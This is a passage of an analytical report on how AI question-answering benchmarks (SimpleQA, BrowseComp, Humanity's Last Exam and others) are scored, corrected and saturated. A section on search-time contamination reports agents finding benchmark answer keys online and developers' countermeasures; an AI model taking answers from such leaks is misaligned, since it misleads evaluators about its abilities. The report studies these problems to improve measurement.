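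Their first complaint was repetition. The original has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because its writers found it easy to produce many questions of one kind. Such questions are not independent, so they make the sample less informative than its size suggests. The table shows the main steps of the revision and what each did to the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro. (F1 on SimpleQA combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct, as explained below.)

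| After this step | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove shared sources and similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
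| Remove questions that three older models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Accepting a range for numerical answers changed only the grading. The original rules required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, even where sources differ slightly. For the question of how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and the new rules accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

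Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 questions for conflicting sources and dropped 145, or 12 percent, far more than OpenAI's estimate of 3 percent would suggest. But they had already favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Such a filter can concentrate faulty questions, as it may have done in HotpotQA, so 12 percent is probably too high for the original set. DeepSeek's score of 97.1 with search also fits OpenAI's estimate better.

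The last step made the test harder to leave developers more room to improve. It roughly cancelled the effect of the corrections, so average scores on the two versions are almost the same. But GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. The choice of the three models used for filtering may explain some of these changes, because they included GPT-4o and a predecessor of the two Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both versions.

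Three months later, Google DeepMind reported 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5 for its predecessor. Google's table, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), lists 29.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34.9 for GPT-5.1. The older GPT-5 had scored 52.3 in the test by Haas and colleagues, and OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to have lost so much factual knowledge.

Differences in how often models decline could account for much of this. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, reports in *SimpleQA Verified* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent of the questions, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that declines 64 percent can get at most 36 percent right, even if it could have answered more of them correctly.

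On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that it wants their best guess. The models it retested declined an average of 15 percent of questions before the change and under 1 percent after it. Epoch AI withdrew its earlier scores because the new ones measure knowledge and are much less affected by a model's caution. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report from the same month, kept the original scoring, as did others.

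SimpleQA Verified remained in use in 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro's score was well short of saturation. Later models may score considerably higher. Contamination could account for part of any increase, because the questions have been public since 2024 and newer models train on newer text. Epoch AI suspects contamination in one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. When a model answers without search, it is hard to tell whether it has memorised the benchmark or knows the facts.

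### What declining is worth

Epoch AI's instruction makes sense for measuring knowledge, but people who rely on a model's answers also need to know how often it is wrong. The first two rows below are OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, and the other two are Haas and colleagues' results on SimpleQA Verified.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | F1 | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
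| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 29.7 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24.1 | −51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 | −41.3 |

o4-mini's share of correct answers is two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's. On 1,000 questions, that means 20 more correct answers and 490 more wrong ones, and the user can't easily tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

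If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses p points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75p per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26p. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever p is above 2/49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would accept about 25 more wrong answers to get one more correct one. That could be reasonable in a quiz without penalties, or where checking an answer takes a second, but hardly for someone looking up a drug dose.

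Wei and colleagues proposed F1 as a compromise. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct, i incorrect and n declined answers, it works out as

F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

This formula still rewards a good deal of guessing. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the denominator, whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is greater than half the current F1 score. This threshold is lower than the one in Wei and colleagues' paper, which notes that guessing always raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% sure.

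Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 35.0 in the first results, so guessing would have raised its score if more than 17.5 percent of the guesses were right. If it had guessed on every question it declined and got a fifth of them right, its correct answers would have risen by 7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28, and its F1 would have gone up to 35.9. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same F1, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

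A fixed penalty for wrong answers removes this incentive. If a wrong answer loses p points, a guess raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. But someone has to choose the penalty, and with a penalty of 1, a useless model that declines every question would score 0 and rank above GPT-5-thinking-mini.

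Declining to answer helps only if a model declines the questions it would get wrong. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models how confident they were, and found that the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. They also asked each question 100 times. For o1-preview, the share of times it gave its most common answer roughly matched the probability that the answer was correct.

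Some developers now report scores that penalise wrong answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company subtracted incorrect answers from correct ones on SimpleQA Verified and two other closed-book tests. One of these, AA-Omniscience, covers 41 topics. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for the share of correct answers, but fifteenth for avoiding a wrong answer when it did not have the right one.

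Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, about the same as for Mythos 5. The newer model declined less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. A net score of 0.57 could mean 57 percent correct with no errors, or 78.5 percent correct and 21.5 percent wrong, so readers need the full breakdown to know how often a model answers incorrectly.

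## BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam: tests made hard on purpose

Search agents answered almost every SimpleQA question within about a year, largely because the questions name the person or award to look up. In April 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are just as short but much harder to find. Three months earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI had released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that models at the time had failed to answer. By autumn 2026, the best search agents scored a little over 90 percent on BrowseComp, and their scores were too close together to rank them. The best reported score on Humanity's Last Exam was 70 percent, which is better than it looks because many of the reference answers are wrong.

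### Questions written backwards from the answer

*BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose writers started from a fact and worked back to a question. A writer picks a person, event or document, lists several of its properties, and asks what has all of them. Each property fits many things, so searching for one property alone doesn't help much.

One sample question asks for a paper presented at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, between 2018 and 2023. Its first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and its fourth author at the University of Pennsylvania. The answer is "Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers". A reader can confirm this title in a few minutes by looking up two authors, but finding it is hard because there are thousands of papers to consider and conference websites don't list where authors went to college.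 HotpotQA questions also require combining facts, but in its bridge questions one article leads to the next.

BrowseComp's question writers checked that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent could not answer each question, and that five simple Google searches did not reveal the answer. They also aimed for questions that another person could not solve in ten minutes.

For a human baseline, other question writers attempted the questions without AI help and could give up after two hours. They gave up on 71 percent of the questions, and 86 percent of the answers they found matched the reference, so they got about a quarter of all the questions right. This baseline is easy for a search agent to beat, because an agent can keep reading pages long after a person would give up.

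A question writer who works backwards knows that the reference answer fits the description, but usually can't rule out that another answer fits too. A second EMNLP paper that also matched the clues about its authors would be a correct answer but score zero. Nobody has published a full check of how often this happens, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

### BrowseComp after eighteen months

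Developers reported most of the scores themselves. Steel.dev collects these scores along with the settings used, and Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists older ones. The table also draws on *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, and on LLM Reference, another aggregator.

| Date | System | Tools and setting | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | none | 0.6 | Wei, Sun and colleagues |
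| April 2025 | GPT-4o | web browsing | 1.9 | Wei, Sun and colleagues |
| April 2025 | OpenAI deep research | web browsing | 51.5 | Wizwand |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | web browsing | 68.9 | Wizwand |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | web search | 77.9 | Steel.dev |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | search, browsing, Python | 85.9 | Steel.dev |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | web search | 90.1 | Steel.dev |
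| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | search and code, one agent | 88.0 | Steel.dev |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | search and code, several agents | 93.3 | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | web search, four parallel agents | 92.2 | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | web search, one agent | 91.2 | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | search and code, one agent | 90.8 | Steel.dev |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | web search, one agent | 91.5 | OpenAI |
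| November 2026 | Ornith-1.5-397B | not specified | 86.6 | LLM Reference |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score of 91 percent has a standard error of 0.8 points, and two models need to be about 2.2 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are within 1.4 points of each other, so BrowseComp can no longer rank the best single agents.

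BrowseComp is probably saturated rather than stagnated. The best score rose by 12 points between December 2025 and April 2026, but the best single-agent score rose by only 1.4 points in the next five months, even though the models released in that time were much better at other things. Mythos 5's score with several agents suggests that the highest achievable score is at least about 93. If it is close to 100, single agents still fail on about one solvable question in twelve, and "stagnated at a high level" would be the better description.

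The scores also depend heavily on how the developer sets up the search. A long search fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the developer has to decide what to keep. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 with a simple method of condensing its history and 78.6 with one that discards it. AREX-2, a small model with 27 billion parameters that is allowed up to 1,500 steps per question, scored 84.0, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6.

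OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, tries to separate the effect of the model from the effect of search by holding the model fixed and varying the search provider and the number of searches. Its best configuration in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of search through Perplexity, scored 89.0, with a 95 percent confidence range of 86.2 to 91.3. Anthropic reported 90.8 for the same model, which is within that range.

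For a while, at least, the hard part of BrowseComp was finding the right pages. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k* lists a score of 92.0 for GPT-5.2 on a variant that gives the model a long collection of search results along with the question. GPT-5.2 Pro, the more powerful version, scored 77.9 when it had to do its own searching. Systems with similar scores still differ in how many tokens they use. Claude Mythos Preview scored 3 points higher than Opus 4.6 but used about a fifth as many tokens.

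### An exam made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, is hard because most people lack the expertise to answer its questions, however patient they are. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes how the organisers made it. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed.

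One question describes a small paired bone embedded in the tissue where a hummingbird's tail muscle attaches and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer that an LLM judge can check. Fourteen percent of all questions include an image.

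Contributors first tested each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees cut these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose a public set and a private one. The private set is meant to detect when a model does well on the public questions only because its developers trained it on them.

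The models used in the filter still got a few questions right, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. According to the *Nature* paper, small changes in scores near zero are therefore weak evidence of progress.

The organisers' first preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), said they had designed the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* version drops that phrase and leaves "Humanity's Last Exam" out of its title. It says that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research, because the questions have known answers and someone else has already posed them.

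### From 8 to 70 percent

Models have taken Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools, and people often mix up the two sets of scores. The models tested on the day of release had no tools. A few weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research had "stormed past" its competitors with 26.6 percent, but deep research could search the web and the others could not.

Some of the later scores in the table come from the aggregators LLM Reference (*HLE With Tools*) and AI Stats, and from the page *Humanity's Last Exam* in an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tested several models on the questions without images.

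| Date | System | Tools | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | none | 2.7 | *Nature* paper |
| January 2025 | o1 | none | 8.0 | *Nature* paper |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | none, text questions only | 8.5 | *Nature* paper |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | web search | 26.6 | Fortune |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | none | 25.3 | *Nature* paper |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | none, text questions only | 40.4 | Zhai and colleagues |
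| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | yes, not specified | 58.7 | AI Stats |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | none | 56.8 | Summary of Anthropic's report |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | search and code | 64.7 | Summary of Anthropic's report |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none | 42.7 | LLM Reference |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | yes, not specified | 60.0 | LLM Reference |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | yes, not specified | 57.2 | OpenAI |
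| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | yes, not specified | 65.0 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | yes, not specified | 70.0 | LLM Reference |

Unlike BrowseComp, the exam still separates the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead of 5 points over Claude Fable 5.1 is almost four standard errors on 2,500 questions. Some of that lead may come from different tools and judges, but Moonshot AI also reported 56.0 for Kimi K3 in July, 14 points less than it reported for K3.1 Pro three months later.

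GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, which is odd because two-fifths of the exam is mathematics and GPT-6 Astra appears to be stronger at mathematics. OpenAI reports that it solved 97.6 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, compared with 87.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Perhaps it does worse on the obscure facts in the other subjects. But because a model that can do research mathematics missed more than 40 percent of the questions, the exam is also worth checking for errors.

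### The dispute over the answer key

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, ran such a check in July 2025. It used a literature-search agent to compare the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers with published research, and had human experts check a sample. It concluded that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicts about 29 percent of the answers, give or take about 4 points.

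One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The exam's answer is oganesson. Physicists had made a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and hardly counts as terrestrial matter. It also blamed the review process, since the organisers had told reviewers they didn't need to verify a full solution if this would take more than about five minutes. It's hard to see how a reviewer could have checked the hummingbird question in that time.

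The organisers had their own experts review chemistry, biology and health questions, and estimated that about 18 percent had disputed answers. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because experts who find conflicting evidence in the literature may still disagree about whether the reference answer is wrong. Even the lower figure is about six times OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA. The organisers also announced a version of the exam that they would keep correcting.

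The organisers had already revised the exam to replace questions whose answers were easy to look up. The exam started with about 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, the organisers used search-enabled models to flag the ones that seemed easy to look up, checked those by hand, and replaced some of them from a backup pool.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted the question eight times each, and in-house experts decided whether it passed. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, producing 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain", often because settling them needed specialists the project did not have. Many of the corrections affect only the explanation, which doesn't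 count towards a model's score.

One corrected question concerns a method for speeding up language models, where a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each word. It asks for the expected acceptance rate if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The original author may well have meant the practical effect, but a model that gave the textbook answer could not have inferred this from the question.

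On the corrected exam, all seven models with listed results scored higher:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
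| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The order of the models stayed the same, but the faulty answer key had exaggerated some of the gaps between them. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5.

These results allow a rough estimate of the original exam's ceiling. The gain on the whole exam should equal the gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the exam. For GPT-5.2 that share is

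9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 0.26

and four of the other six models give the same figure. So the corrections altered the wording or answer of about 26 percent of the text-only questions. Some of these changes only repaired a garbled formula, and a good answer could match the old key anyway. Depending on the model, the score on the old version of these questions was between 17 and 40 percent of the score on the new one. If a perfect answerer matched the old key at the same rate, it would lose 60 to 83 percent of those 26 points:

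100 − 0.83 × 26 ≈ 78

100 − 0.60 × 26 ≈ 84

On this estimate, the ceiling is about 78 to 84 percent, before counting errors among the 689 uncertain questions. If a quarter of those have wrong answers, the ceiling falls by up to another 7 points.

The estimate depends on the corrections being right. Alibaba develops two of the models in the original test, and its experts saw models' answers while deciding on the corrections, so they could have favored the answers models tend to give. Still, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its competitors.

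Humanity's Last Exam was not saturated in October 2026, because the best models' scores still differed widely. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 70 percent, may have had only 10 or 15 points left to gain, and possibly fewer. The exam could therefore saturate at a score that most readers would consider mediocre.

Some evaluators have already moved to a different version of HLE. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond as a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and models answer them without tools. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score of any model it had tested. HLE-Diamond scores can't be added to the table above because the questions are different.

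### Answers that leak through search

A model that can search the web may find the benchmark itself instead of evidence for an answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined the logs of search agents working on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For about 3 percent of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset, with answers, on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percent.

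Multiplied together, these figures come to less than half a point on the whole benchmark. That matters little for the exam, where the leading models are several points apart, but more for BrowseComp, where half a point is a third of the distance between the best single agents and GPT-5.5 Pro. The figures are also from 2025, and agents now read far more pages per question, while more pages discuss the questions. In a few cases, a model looking for an answer online has found a benchmark's answer key.

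Developers try to prevent this in different ways. When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a source. According to LLM Reference, Meta's blocklist for Muse Spark 1.1 covers Hugging Face, Kaggle and two other sites. The same page gives no details of the search tools or any blocklist for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest scorer.

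Humanity's Last Exam questions are supposed to resist a web search, yet tools added 8 points to Claude Mythos Preview's score and 17 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Much of this gain could be legitimate. A model can use code to do a long calculation, or find a specialist paper that the search tools of early 2025 missed when Scale AI looked for easy questions. Leaked answers could also account for some of the gain, but scores alone can't show how much.

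Testing a model without tools avoids this problem, but the model may still have seen the questions in training. The *Nature* paper separately lists models released after the exam, because their developers had access to the questions.

### Three other ways to make search hard

BrowseComp hides the answer among a huge number of candidates. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions for which a web search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. A model will probably find something quickly, but the difficulty is deciding whether to believe it, and a model that trusts the top result will often be wrong.

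Seal-0, the hardest part of SealQA, has 111 questions that ordinary chat models almost always failed. At publication, o3 with tools scored 17.1 percent and o4-mini scored 6.3. In November 2025, Moonshot AI reported 56.3 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. With so few questions, the standard error on that score is almost 5 points, so Seal-0 can show a jump of this size but can't rank models with similar scores.

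*MoNaCo* (2025), by Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, is hard because a question can take dozens or hundreds of steps to answer, though no single step is difficult. To find out whether left-wing parties in Europe are more often led by women than right-wing ones, someone has to list the countries, list each country's parties, classify them, and look up every leader. The answer is often a long list, and a model loses recall for each entry it leaves out. The best F1 at publication was 61.2 percent, and the main problems were missing entries and invented ones.

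Asking for a list also makes the score more informative. A BrowseComp answer is either right or wrong, so an agent that does nine-tenths of the work but doesn't reach the answer scores zero. On MoNaCo, a model that finds 45 of 50 correct entries and includes no incorrect ones has a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95.

Song, Liu and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) that most multi-step questions give too much help. HotpotQA's questions often spell out the path from one fact to the next, and BrowseComp's list so many properties that an agent can generate candidates and test them. Their benchmark, WebDetective, gives neither kind of hint, so the agent has to discover which links are worth following. The agent works in a closed copy of Wikipedia, arranged so that it can reach the answer only through the intermediate pages.

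This lets the researchers see whether an agent that answered incorrectly had failed to find the evidence or had found everything it needed. Many of the 25 models they tested often answered incorrectly even when they had all the evidence, and models rarely declined to answer when evidence was missing. A closed copy of Wikipedia also keeps out web pages that discuss the benchmark, which BrowseComp cannot do.

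### Whether starting near zero bought time

Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, advises people to release a benchmark while the best models still score close to zero. A test should stay useful for longer if the top score starts at 5 percent rather than 50, because models have more room to improve.

Humanity's Last Exam followed this rule, which probably delayed its saturation somewhat. The table's best score without tools rose from 8.5 percent in January 2025 to 56.8 percent in April 2026, or about 3.3 points a month. At that pace, an exam that started at 40 percent would have reached the same score nine or ten months sooner. Some of the early rise may not be progress, because a new model that makes different mistakes from the models used to filter the questions will gain a few points without being better.

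The filter that gave Humanity's Last Exam its low starting scores, like HotpotQA's, probably also favoured questions with wrong reference answers, which would lower the highest score a model can reach. If that ceiling really is around 80 percent, the exam lost about 20 points of range at the top, which offsets much of the roughly 30 it gained at the bottom.

When BrowseComp came out, only models that were not built to browse scored near zero. GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9 percent, but OpenAI's deep research scored 51.5 percent, and a year later GPT-5.5 Pro reached 90 percent. Scores on Seal-0 also rose, though less, from almost zero for chat models to 56 percent for a model trained to search. A score near zero may only mean that developers have not yet trained a model for that kind of task, and once they do, scores can approach the maximum within months.

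A benchmark can also be useful when models already score near the top. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, which would normally make the test useless for comparing them. The researchers then grouped the prompts into families of four variants and gave credit only when a model succeeded consistently across the variants and across repeated attempts. Under this rule, the same five models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 percent.

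## How long benchmarks last, and whether the time is getting shorter

BrowseComp could no longer rank the best single search agents fifteen months after its release. SQuAD 2.0 took up to three years to reach the same point. Comparisons like this have persuaded many researchers that benchmarks stop being useful sooner than they used to. Many benchmarks do now last only a year or two, but it is much harder to show that lifespans have shortened since 2018, because a benchmark released last year cannot yet have lasted five years.

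### The dates side by side

The table gives the main dates for the six benchmarks, with separate rows where the dates differ by version or setting. "By" marks the latest possible date. An empty cell means the event had not happened as of the latest recorded scores, and a question mark means the date is unknown.

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline passed | 90 percent reached | Top models indistinguishable |
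|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | September 2018 | by September 2018 | ? |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | June 2018 | March 2019 | by June 2021 | by June 2021 |
| HotpotQA with distractors (F1) | autumn 2018 | | | by June 2025 |
| Natural Questions, open-domain (exact match) | 2019 | no baseline | | by 2022 |
| SimpleQA with search | October 2024 | by autumn 2025 | by autumn 2025 | by autumn 2025 |
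| SimpleQA from memory | October 2024 | no baseline | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | no baseline | | |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |

The scores for SimpleQA from memory stop in February 2026, so its empty cells may be out of date.

Human baselines are not comparable across benchmarks, which makes the apparent drop in the time taken to pass them hard to interpret. That time, counted from release, was 27 months for SQuAD 1.1, nine for SQuAD 2.0 and zero for BrowseComp. BrowseComp's baseline was so low, at about a quarter of the questions, that OpenAI's own agent beat it on the day of release. Depending on the choice of human testers, the SQuAD 1.1 baseline was passed as early as January 2017 or as late as April 2020, 7 or 46 months after release.

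A fixed threshold of 90 percent avoids this problem but doesn't work for a benchmark whose highest achievable score is below 90. If wrong reference answers limit scores on Humanity's Last Exam to about 80 percent, no model will reach the threshold, and the exam will never appear saturated. The same is true of Natural Questions when it is scored by exact match.

The date when a benchmark appears saturated also depends on when somebody ran the test. HotpotQA's official leaderboard has stayed at 85 F1 since 2023, yet several chatbots made no mistakes on a cleaned set of its questions in early 2025. Earlier models might have done as well, but nobody had cleaned the questions yet.

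### Earlier estimates and what they counted

Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Both give these estimates to explain why they combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Other researchers have counted how many benchmarks meet a stated criterion, but their criteria differ.

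Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, used the human baseline. They wrote that models once took decades to pass it and now routinely did so within a few years. To compare benchmarks on one chart, they set each benchmark's first score to −1 and the human score to 0, which amounts to

scaled score = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

When SQuAD 2.0 was released, the best model had an F1 of 66.3 and people had 89.5. Five months later, BERT scored 83.1. On a scale where the first model is at −1 and people are at 0, BERT's score is (83.1 − 89.5) / (89.5 − 66.3) = −0.28, so it had closed 72 percent of the gap.

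GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, came out in 2018. Its creators thought that solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but models saturated it within a year. By April 2021, models also scored higher than people on SuperGLUE, its harder successor from 2019.

Comparing decades with years is partly unfair, since no benchmark released in 2018 could have taken decades to saturate by 2021. Still, GLUE lasted one year, regardless of how long other benchmarks from 2018 lasted.

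*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers far more benchmarks, 3,765 in language processing and computer vision, and uses no threshold. It groups curves of record scores over time by their shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose continuously, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden jump.

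Ott and colleagues had no independent ceilings for so many benchmarks, so they measured each improvement against the total rise up to the last reported result. On HotpotQA with distractors, the best F1 rose from 59.0 to 82.2 by the end of 2019 and to 85.0 by 2023, so 89 percent of the total rise came in the first fourteen months. Measured this way, the curve looks like early saturation, although the best system was still below the human baseline. They therefore call the flattened group "saturation/stagnation" and say that waning interest in a benchmark can produce the same shape.

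They also included only curves with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. If models saturated a benchmark in eight months and researchers then moved on, it is missing from the 1,079, so the study is a poor guide to the shortest lifespans. It does show that many benchmarks never reach saturation. Only about half of the 3,765 had results from three or more dates.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, studied 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to announce their models. They counted a benchmark as saturated once a model from any of these companies had scored at least 80 percent. By that measure, 27 were saturated. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two were older benchmarks of video understanding.

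Deveci and Ataman conclude that models have already passed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but their own numbers don't quite support this. Their percentages work out to 25 unpassed benchmarks, of which 15 came out in 2025, 8 in 2024 and 2 earlier. Even if all 27 of the passed benchmarks came out before 2025, 10 of the 37 from that period, or 27 percent, would still have been unpassed.

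The unpassed benchmarks are young, which is not surprising either. The researchers collected their scores in August 2025, when a benchmark from that year was at most eight months old. Companies also tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it and adopt new ones with room for improvement, which makes the unpassed group even younger.

Son, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *KAIO*, applied the same 80 percent threshold to Korean benchmarks and reported some very short times.

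| Benchmark | Released | Time until a model scored 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | September 2020 | about 31 months |
| GPQA Diamond (English) | November 2023 | about 15 months |
| Ko-HellaSwag | November 2023 | within about 25 weeks |
| Ko-TruthfulQA | February 2024 | within about 25 weeks |
| KSM | January 2025 | about 6 months |
| KMMLU-Pro | May 2025 | about 3 months |

Of the two newest Korean benchmarks, only KMMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, clearly saturated faster than the earlier ones. Both have been reported as faster, but KSM, a mathematics benchmark, took six months, or 26 weeks, compared with 25 weeks for Ko-HellaSwag. Ko-HellaSwag is a Korean version of an English benchmark from 2019, so its 25 weeks may reflect how quickly models learned to handle Korean rather than how long the task itself stayed hard.

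The list of Korean benchmarks also includes only those that models had already passed. It would leave out a Korean benchmark from 2024 that was still hard in 2025, so it can't show how common such quick saturation is.

Son and colleagues justify the threshold by arguing that above 80 percent, differences between models mostly reflect faulty questions. But 80 percent is too low for some benchmarks. SimpleQA's ceiling is about 97 percent, and SQuAD scores between 92 and 95 percent still predicted how well programs would read other texts. The threshold may also be too high for small benchmarks. Son and colleagues' own benchmark, KAIO, has 44 mathematics problems. When it was new, the two best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.8 and 52.3 percent, well below the threshold. With so few problems, that gap of 10.5 points is only about one standard error, so the scores could hardly distinguish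 the two models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, makes the broadest claim. Its summary says that tests meant to stay challenging for years are now "saturated in months", while a later passage says harder tests last "only a few years". The summary's example is Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. But the exam had not saturated by October 2026, 21 months after its release.

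### An index of saturation for 60 benchmarks

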